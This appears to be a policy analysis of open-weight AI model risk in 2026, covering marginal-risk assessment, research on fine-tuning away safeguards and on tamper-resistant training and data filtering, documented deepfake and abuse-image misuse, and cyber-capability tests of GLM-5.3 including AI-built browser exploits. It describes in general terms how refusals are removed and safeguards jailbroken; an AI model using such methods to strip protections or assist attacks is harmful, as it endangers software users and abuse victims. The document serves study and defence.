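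People also draw different conclusions from a short lag. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models had come so close that there was little point in arguing over limits on the closed model. At the time, tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to closed models to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards.

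Policymakers need the forecast as well as the release-day comparison of marginal risk. Suppose an open-weight model published in June adds almost no risk, but the best closed model at that time could do serious harm without its safeguards. An accurate assessment of the open-weight model would justify publishing it. That assessment would give no reason to expect December's open-weight models to be harmless too, and the closed model gives some reason to expect that they won't be.

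### Repeating the assessment for each model

Supporters of the method can reply that it was never meant to give a permanent verdict. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that marginal risk would change as models and society's defences changed. If the 2024 biology trials no longer describe current models, researchers should run new trials. Hong and colleagues similarly conclude that biosecurity policy must adapt to new evidence and "cannot be a static determination based on current models".

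This answers the objection in principle. An outdated assessment is a reason to do another, and setting policy by absolute risk has the same difficulty, since the absolute risk of future models is no easier to measure in advance. It is still unclear whether anyone can produce good assessments as fast as developers produce models.

The laboratory trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. In October 2025, Epoch AI put open-weight models' average lag in general ability at around three months, so they had probably overtaken most of the trial's models in general ability before the results were published. Z.ai took about three months to go from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, so nobody could run a trial like this for every release.

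Tests without human participants take much less time, and developers can run them before releasing a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But such tests would have poorly predicted the result of the laboratory trial, in which models that scored very well on biology benchmarks gave novices only modest help. Errors of this kind would tend to exaggerate danger, which is the safer mistake for a developer that can't withdraw its model. The tests can also understate danger if researchers don't find the best way to use a model.

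A practical compromise would be to run the slow trials on closed models and apply the results to open-weight models later. Hong and colleagues in effect did the first part. To give useful warning, results would have to appear before open-weight models catch up with the closed models tested, so researchers might need to share preliminary findings with governments and developers well before publication. Findings could also have an expiry date. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, an assessment that found no danger in the best closed models would support open release for about four months, after which someone would have to check again.

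That would require more discipline than most developers have shown. The review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that many open-weight models do not get even one thorough assessment. The reply is much stronger as a description of how the method should work than as one of how companies now use it.

### The warnings about GPT-2 and GPT-4

Advocates of openness also point out that people have predicted danger from the next model before. Nathan Lambert's April 2026 Interconnects essay, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, recalls similar alarm about open weights when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023. He writes that both waves of concern "came and went". Many people had expected disinformation to make open text models unacceptable somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but Lambert writes that other bottlenecks limited that harm.

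This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts based on a model's abilities alone. The forecasts for the 2025 laboratory trial were also too high, even though specialists made them about a narrowly defined task. People who say that the next open-weight model will cause a disaster should explain which harm they mean, who would cause it and what currently stops them.

The record is weaker evidence about models that can do things GPT-2 and GPT-4 could not. We would expect a series of harmless releases before the first harmful one, whether that release is near or far away. Lambert found the Mythos case harder to dismiss because attacks on computer systems were a present and tangible problem, whereas much of the fear about GPT-4 had concerned hypothetical biological risks. He accepted that cyberattacks might make releasing text models above some level of ability "morally grey". He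 also thinks open-weight image models have already crossed a line by making it easy to produce sexual images of people without their consent.

### Time to prepare

Lambert mainly argues that the delay between closed models and the open-weight models that follow them is an advantage. He describes a gap of 6 to 18 months between a capability appearing in a closed laboratory and someone reproducing it in the open. He calls this a good balance between safety and a useful open ecosystem, because society gets to see what a capability does while a company can still control it, and everyone else gets the benefits later.

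The lags measured since then are mostly shorter, partly because Lambert counts from when a laboratory has the capability and the other estimates count from public release. But defenders cannot use a model that a company is only testing internally, so counting from public release often gives a better idea of how long they have. Lambert also expected the best open-weight models to fall further behind in general ability in the near future, while staying fairly close in narrow areas such as writing code. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when it was released in November, down from 95 days for Kimi K3 in the summer.

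As with staged release, a delay helps only if defenders use it. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A flaw remains a danger until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the number of flaws found does not measure how much safer the delay made people. Lambert himself asked in April how much people could fix in a few months and what would never get fixed. He also objected to relying on a single private company to judge the security of infrastructure used around the world, and argued that open models close to Mythos' level would help outsiders assess the danger.

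### The cost of running the largest models

Lambert also argues that an attacker who downloads the weights still needs software that lets the model use tools, and enough computing power to run it. To illustrate, he made a rough guess that Mythos might have about eight trillion parameters, compared with about one trillion for the largest open-weight models at the time. He also guessed that running a model of that size might take around 100 of Nvidia's H100 processors and cost about $10,000 a day. On that estimate, a criminal group could afford to run such a model for a while, but a teenager with a laptop could not.

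As noted earlier, cost limits who can run a private copy, but AISI's measurements suggest that it limits individual tasks much less. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same amount of use cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for using the models through a service, where a provider may notice misuse, and not for running a model in secret. But they show that someone who uses a model only a little does not have to pay the full cost of a cluster that could serve many customers.

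The hardware needed for a given level of performance also falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. Well-funded groups can therefore run an open-weight equivalent of a closed model a few months after it appears, and if the trend continues, many more people can run a smaller equivalent at home within a year. The cost argument is thus a stronger reason to expect harm to spread gradually than to expect it not to spread.

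On 30 October, after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities had come to light, Lambert reconsidered his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by the claim but wrote that he was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry works with software, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for that.

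## Experiments on removing safeguards by fine-tuning

Most evaluations test a model as its developer publishes it. Advocates of restricted release object that people can modify an open-weight model after downloading it, so evaluators should judge it in its modified form.

There is little dispute about the technical facts. The most thorough account is the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 case for restriction, and Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the 2024 marginal-risk framework. The review explains that anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the filters that surround it and alter the behaviour trained into its weights. People can remove a model's refusals at low cost, and have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to do so.

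Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that training on harmless, widely used data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork could make it less safe.

Supporters of marginal-risk assessment can accept all of this, because the method does not require testers to use the published version. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, for example, used a version trained to stop refusing. The objection therefore applies to assessments that do not test such a version. How much it matters depends on whether developers can make harmful modification difficult, and on how well closed models' safeguards work.

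### Willingness and knowledge

A model may fail to help with a dangerous task because it refuses or because it does not know how. Ordinary safety training changes the model's willingness but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so someone who reverses that training does not have to teach the model any science. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities. EleutherAI's article about the same research, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, gives the example of a model that never refuses questions about bombs but does not know how to make one.

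A modified model that answers every harmful request may answer many of them badly, particularly if the modification damaged its general abilities, so measuring compliance alone can overstate the danger. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that some heavily altered models scored as very harmful on compliance but had lost much of the ability that would make them useful to an attacker. They therefore counted tampering as successful only if the model kept most of its general performance.

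### Training meant to resist tampering

Many researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Circuit breaking, one of the better-known methods, works on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. It trains the model to keep its usual activations on harmless text and to produce unrelated ones on harmful text, which disrupts the processing needed for a useful answer. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. Other methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training, aiming to make the finished model resist actual attacks of this kind.

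Papers that propose these defences often report that the defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, which are small updates to the weights. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps. The results differ partly because each team chooses its own attacks and measures.

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test models in the same way. They evaluated 21 open-weight models, five of which were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering, they ran 40 trials to find the settings that worked best for the attacker. All 21 models ended with a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while losing no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

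An attacker can also train for longer than a defence's designers allowed for. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences against this on four open-weight models. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than when it was released. However, even a small increase would count, and the defences varied in effectiveness. One kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences can delay or disrupt malicious fine-tuning but that developers should not yet treat them as durable.

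Casper and colleagues report that methods that do survive repeated fine-tuning tend to make models less knowledgeable and less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, a prominent method, out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. Earlier tests had found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and harmed unrelated abilities.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

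If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, developers could try to prevent the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some on all the data and others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small language model trained to distinguish worrying biology from ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents didn't need the second stage, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, which was 8.4% of the main training set.

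The team then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly more than filtering did.

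The filtered models resisted further training more than ten times as long as those with only post-training defences when the researchers fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, so filtering also protects better against accidental damage.

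The team found no loss of unrelated abilities, but acknowledges that standard tests could miss some of the effects. The filter also discarded many harmless documents. The team trained the models only until the unfiltered one got half the answers right on the original biology test, so the experiment does not show how well filtering would work in a model near the frontier.

Ten thousand steps is also a small obstacle in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable data were available. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the data to be harder to obtain, and note that the relatively harmless dataset and tests they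 used cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum might deter an individual but not a state, and a second attacker would not have to pay it if the first shared the data.

### When a user supplies the missing material

A model does not need to have learned a fact if someone gives it a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the supplied text, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the defences held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

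This weakness may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who has found the right document can read it without a model. They also designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the summary. Serious misuse would probably require combining many sources and noticing which were wrong, and a model with no background in the subject might do this poorly. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers online. They suspect the same is true of models, but know of no direct test in large models.

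O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the subject.

Filtering seems to work best on specialised knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It has done much less to prevent toxic language or a general readiness to comply with harmful requests, because neither requires precise facts. Offensive hacking is even harder to filter out because it relies on much of the same knowledge as defending a network. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. They also report that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective, which suggests that success depends on how a developer filters. The best evidence for filtering therefore concerns biology, while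 the most immediate worry about open-weight models in 2026 is cyberattacks.

### Later experiments with filtering

Later studies have made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only individual tokens from training documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

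The large model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology and no detectable ability in other subjects. Restoring its medical performance took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a standard "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Rathi and Radford also found that token filtering made the model easier to train to refuse medical questions. This counters the worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to avoid it.

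Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had removed. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one. The results below are for their largest models, with about one billion parameters. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the correct answer, so a larger rise in loss on biology questions means more unintended damage.

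| Defence | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering | Rise in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 times | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 times | 0.59 |

Suppression was by far the most resistant to fine-tuning, and it did less damage to knowledge of biology than unlearning or token filtering. Its advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But every defence eventually failed, and undoing suppression took 2.09 million tokens, only 0.01% of the number used to train the model. Glarou and Jaggi caution that the trend may not continue in larger models or apply to truly hazardous knowledge.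 The largest open-weight models have roughly a thousand times as many parameters as theirs.

The absolute number of fine-tuning tokens needed to undo a safeguard varies widely between studies. Document filtering withstood hundreds of millions of tokens in *Deep Ignorance* but failed after 100,000 in *DETER*. The studies used different subjects, models and filters. They also used different definitions of recovery, such as predicting medical text as well as an unfiltered model or answering test questions correctly. A developer therefore can't use the token count from one study as the safety margin for another model.

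Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of human text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data and found that the models got worse on viral proteins but performed almost the same on others. The effect was larger in bigger models. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

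Much of the relevant protein data is already public, so the expense of collecting it, which O'Brien and colleagues rely on, offers little protection here. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with limits on access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Limiting access to the data could still allow open weights. Their results give this option some support, because when they removed only some viral families, the models did worse mainly on those families and did not pick up the missing ability from the others.

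### Which safeguards developers report

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, as of October that year.

| Safeguard | Families whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
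| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing where copies and modified versions go | 0 of 10 |

Developers may have used safeguards that their reports don't mention. The first row may also look better than it should. Two of the six reports give the subject at most three sentences, and some of the others describe data used late in training, when the model may already have learned the dangerous material. The fine-tuning study of Inkling suggests that practice may have improved since then. But Inkling's developer, Thinking Machines, calls the removal of dangerous abilities through data selection or later training "an active research question rather than an established solution".

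The review lists 16 unsolved technical problems. Nobody can yet predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability from documents that each look harmless, or whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters. Filtering also has to work across many languages, and for images as well as text. Most tests of tampering cover only fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in other ways. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to tampering to form a meaningful barrier to misuse. They add that companies have little incentive to find out, since the work is expensive and any safeguard will resist tampering only up to a point.

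### How much safer closed models are

Advocates of openness reply that closed models' safeguards also fail. Rathi and Radford, one of whom works at Anthropic, write that even the classifiers guarding closed models are defeated by jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) that take few resources to find. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through a service. Egler, Schulman and Carlini note in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning with auditing agents* (2025) that customers can use this access to bypass safeguards, sometimes with training data that looks harmless. The relevant measure is therefore the difference in harm between publishing a model's weights and restricting access to the same model. The 2024 framework already allows this comparison.

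Suppose 100 people would try to use a model for serious harm whether or not it was open, and nothing would stop them if they had the weights. Publishing the weights lets 90 more of them go ahead if the closed service would have stopped 90, but only 30 more if it would have stopped 30. The open model's safeguards fail completely in both cases, so the added risk depends only on how well the closed model's safeguards work.

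A closed provider can improve its figure. Egler and colleagues built an automated auditor that inspects a customer's fine-tuning data and can detect harmful fine-tuning before the altered model goes into use. The developer of an open-weight model cannot make this check. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed provider could also turn the main weakness of filtering into an advantage by training a model without dangerous knowledge and supplying the missing documents only to trusted users.

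There is little evidence on how much open-weight and closed models differ in risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which an open-weight developer helped write, accepts that closed models can tolerate higher risk thresholds because their safeguards and restricted access reduce some of the danger, but it gives no figure for the reduction. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the closed model o3 on ability alone, so their results do not show how many attackers o3's safeguards would have stopped. The 2025 laboratory trial does not measure the difference either, because the researchers switched off the closed models' safety classifiers.

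A direct test would give one group of participants a model's weights and another group access to the same model through its ordinary commercial service, then compare how far each got with a harmless substitute for a dangerous task. The test would need to include people skilled enough to modify the weights, or provide copies that had already been modified. Otherwise, the groups might differ only in how well they could use the software.

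Filtering a new model's training data would prevent little misuse if an older, unprotected model had the same abilities, because attackers could use the older one. Resistance to tampering, like the power to withdraw a model, is therefore most valuable in the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of ability. That resistance would have to last until defenders were ready for the next such model.

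## Observed misuse after the release of highly capable open models

Tests of modified models measure what an attacker could do with them, but not how many people try or how much damage they cause. Measuring those requires records of actual misuse. Researchers have many such records for image models but very few for models that can attack computer systems, although cyberattacks dominated the argument about open weights in 2026.

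### Sexual images of real people and of children

The best-documented harm comes from people who use open-weight image models to make sexual images of others without their consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford searched Civitai and Hugging Face, which host open models, and found almost 35,000 that users had fine-tuned to depict a particular person. These models were based on two open-weight families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women, and the subjects included Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers as well as celebrities.

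Some people may have downloaded these models to make ordinary portraits, so the download count could overstate the number of abusers. But one downloaded model can produce any number of images, and the count leaves out models that people share privately.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts said in mid-2025 that the videos they were seeing appeared to come from freely available models that offenders had fine-tuned on abuse material. The annual total includes videos made with any AI model, so it doesn't show how many came from open models.

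The rise in video also matters for the choice of baseline. Video models added a form of abuse material that had barely existed the year before. An analyst who treated all AI-generated abuse material as one category might have expected them to add little, because offenders could already make still images with open models in 2024. An analyst using a moving baseline can detect a change like this only by defining the harm narrowly enough.

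### Why both sides accept this case

Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models add considerable risk. Lambert, who defends open text models, thinks image models have already crossed a line. Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy research centre, also lists non-consensual deepfakes among the malicious uses of open models, along with scams, disinformation and help with cyberattacks.

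The evidence on sexual images of real people is unusually direct because such an image does harm as soon as someone has made and shared it, while a scam email or a software flaw requires a further step. Researchers can also trace the source more easily than for most misuse, since many people who fine-tune models to make these images post the models publicly and name both the person depicted and the original model.

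Closed image models have caused the same harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok, the closed chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A closed service with weak safeguards can evidently do great damage, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' argument that nobody should assume restricted release is safe.

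Later events support the other side. X restricted the image tool for its users once governments began to investigate. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users moved many of them elsewhere, and by July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. Civitai's ban, the kind of measure Kapoor and colleagues had recommended, removed the models from the largest site but could not remove the copies.

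### The release of GLM-5.3

The evidence about cyberattacks mainly concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company considered the model dangerous enough to delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

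The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote at the time that Z.ai also planned to offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the temporary delay with the lasting rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. A registration rule on Z.ai's own service does not bind anyone who runs a private copy. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, had warned that built-in safeguards do not bind such users either, after finding the previous model, GLM-5.2, potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

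Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders, though attackers can also use it to search for vulnerabilities. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company reported that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. Some had been in the software for about 40 years. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code, and a WIRED article reposted by traeai suggested that companies could get a cheaper way to look for hidden bugs.

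### The assessments by CAISI and Anthropic

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. For its own assessment, published on 29 September, Anthropic counted how often the model could build a working exploit for a web browser, meaning code that uses a flaw to make the browser do something its makers did not intend. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had kept from the public in April (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

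If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the test gives no good reason to think that either model is better at this task. The result would still be consistent with GLM-5.3 being somewhat worse, particularly if many attempts targeted the same flaws and so were not fully independent.

Anthropic's other main finding was that simple techniques often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

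Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open-weight rivals as dangerous. Z.ai had a commercial reason to describe the model as powerful as well, since high scores attract users. Its own figures nevertheless put GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use:

| Z.ai's reported results | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
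|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Mythos 5 completed 36% more tasks in six hours than in two, compared with a 24% increase for GLM-5.3. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the ExploitBench score combines everything the model achieved on a task across three revisions. This makes the model look better and means the score does not measure how often a single try succeeds.

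These figures are compatible with Anthropic's, because GLM-5.3 can match a restricted model from April and still trail a later one. Its scores also varied a lot between tests. It beat leading American models on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

Two more groups reached broadly similar conclusions. The AI security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's,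 according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The evidence that GLM-5.3 is highly capable therefore doesn't come only from Anthropic. Whether its release significantly increased the danger depends on the baseline, which these capability scores don't measure.

### GLM-5.3 against a fixed baseline

GLM-5.3 adds a great deal of capability compared with the tools of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) demonstrates this most clearly. It studies the patch gap, the period after a software maker publishes the code for a security fix but before users receive the update. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix has a short time to exploit it.

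The team simulated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, using only information that was public when each version came out. GLM-5.3 found a way to compromise all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could have read files from a person's computer just by getting them to visit a malicious page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

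Such work used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. But the $1,000 figure leaves out most of what the researchers spent. Their work on Firefox cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment. They spent a similar amount on Google Chrome without producing a successful attack. They also had no comparison group of people working without AI, so the experiment establishes what the model can do but doesn't measure how much it helps a particular kind of attacker.

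Capability is also only part of the risk. The Firefox attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October. A real attacker would also have had to bring victims to the page and profit from what it collected. Such steps are the hardest to test in a laboratory.

### GLM-5.3 against earlier open models

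GLM-5.3 was also a clear advance on the models people could already download. In July, CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from early 2026. The Japanese and Irregular results both point to a substantial improvement since then, so GLM-5.3 did not simply duplicate an existing open model, which would have made its marginal risk zero.

However, a doubled test score doesn't imply twice as many attacks. Criminals who lacked a good target or a way to collect money before August would still have lacked them in September. The earlier model may also have provided much of what ordinary criminals needed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were already worried in June that GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible. In the same period, Saxe argued in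 *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that models at that level could let criminals manage teams of hacking agents through the successive stages of an intrusion.

The baseline soon changed again. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Ament and colleagues noted early benchmark results suggesting it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, about ten weeks after the GLM-5.3 weights came out. An assessment of the Kimi release against earlier open models would therefore have included GLM-5.3 in the baseline.

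### GLM-5.3 compared with restricted release

The risk Z.ai added by publishing GLM-5.3's weights, rather than offering the model only through a service, depends on how strong that service's safeguards would have been. Anthropic's results suggest that strong safeguards would have stopped some attackers, because techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude. Compared with a service protected as well as Claude, publishing the weights could have added a lot of risk.

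Z.ai's actual service was less protective than that. Ament and colleagues reported that their work on browser exploits triggered no safeguards or refusals from any company providing GLM-5.3, including Z.ai. They presented the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. For that task, a restricted version with the same safeguards would have blocked nothing that the published weights allowed.

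By publishing the weights, Z.ai still gave up the power to intervene later and let other companies offer the model without Z.ai's controls. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast with Florian Brand, linked to two services that offer open-weight models with their refusals removed. Customers of such services don't need the hardware to run a large model or the skill to modify one. This makes open weights useful to some less capable criminals who would otherwise be deterred by the cost of running a private copy.

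Publishing GLM-5.3 added a large amount of capability compared with 2023 and a meaningful amount compared with GLM-5.2. Compared with a restricted release, it added a little if the imagined service resembles Z.ai's, or a lot if it resembles Anthropic's. Advocates of restriction will tend to picture a service like Anthropic's, and defenders of openness one like Z.ai's.

### Lambert's argument in early October

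If GLM-5.3 had made serious cyberattacks much easier, people might have expected to see some. On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. In a summary of the post the next day, Blanco reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model and that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

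In the same post, he claimed that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. He expected that it would have led to more security incidents and that a leak would have been bad for society, but he thought it would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". In his view, people who warned about open weights had made a falsifiable prediction that current models would cripple computer infrastructure, and the evidence so far was against them.

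Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, gave one of the more dramatic warnings in April, when he said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. A month without visible disaster after the release of a comparable model counts against that claim.

The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weaker evidence against the claim about April than Lambert suggested. Between April and the end of August, selected defenders used Mythos to find thousands of flaws before outsiders could download anything similar. Defenders therefore had nearly five months to prepare for GLM-5.3, whereas a leak in April would have given them none. The month might have been quiet because the danger was exaggerated or because the head start worked, and Lambert's evidence could not distinguish between these explanations.

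### The vulnerability wave and Lambert's second post

Later in October, researchers and companies disclosed a series of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including PHP2Shell, which affected the programming language PHP, and one in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. People began to call the month "Black October". On the 29th, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions.

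The following day, Lambert returned to his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He wrote that the wave marked the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He admitted that he was not a cybersecurity expert and that he should have defined "fine". He thought someone who already expected a difficult period might accept the word, but for anyone else it would understate the turbulence. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted an unstable period without predicting catastrophe. For example, he found Zvi Mowshowitz's warning of "chaos" more reasonable than Wiblin's warning of disaster.

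Lambert did not concede that an open-weight Mythos would have been a disaster, or that anyone had traced the October wave to open models. He wrote that technology companies were having to work much harder on security, but that public infrastructure was not going down. So far, the chaos had been confined to people running large digital products, though he said this could change. He took a *Wall Street Journal* report that incident responders were under strain as a sign that the system was working. He also didn't treat the Binance incident as strong evidence of new harm, because cryptocurrency companies have a long history of being hacked.

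He also kept his broader view that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. He thought the Firefox experiment illustrated why finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm. Ament and colleagues made no claim about whether the overall balance favours attackers or defenders.

His revision therefore mostly changed the word "fine" and left the underlying prediction intact. But the distinction he relied on, between extra work for technology companies and a collapse of public infrastructure, needs a clearer boundary before anyone can test it. A month in which an attack forced a few hospitals to cancel operations would be worse than the first but well short of the second. The warnings he criticised are also hard to test. Anthropic wrote in April that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe", which almost no single month of evidence could refute.

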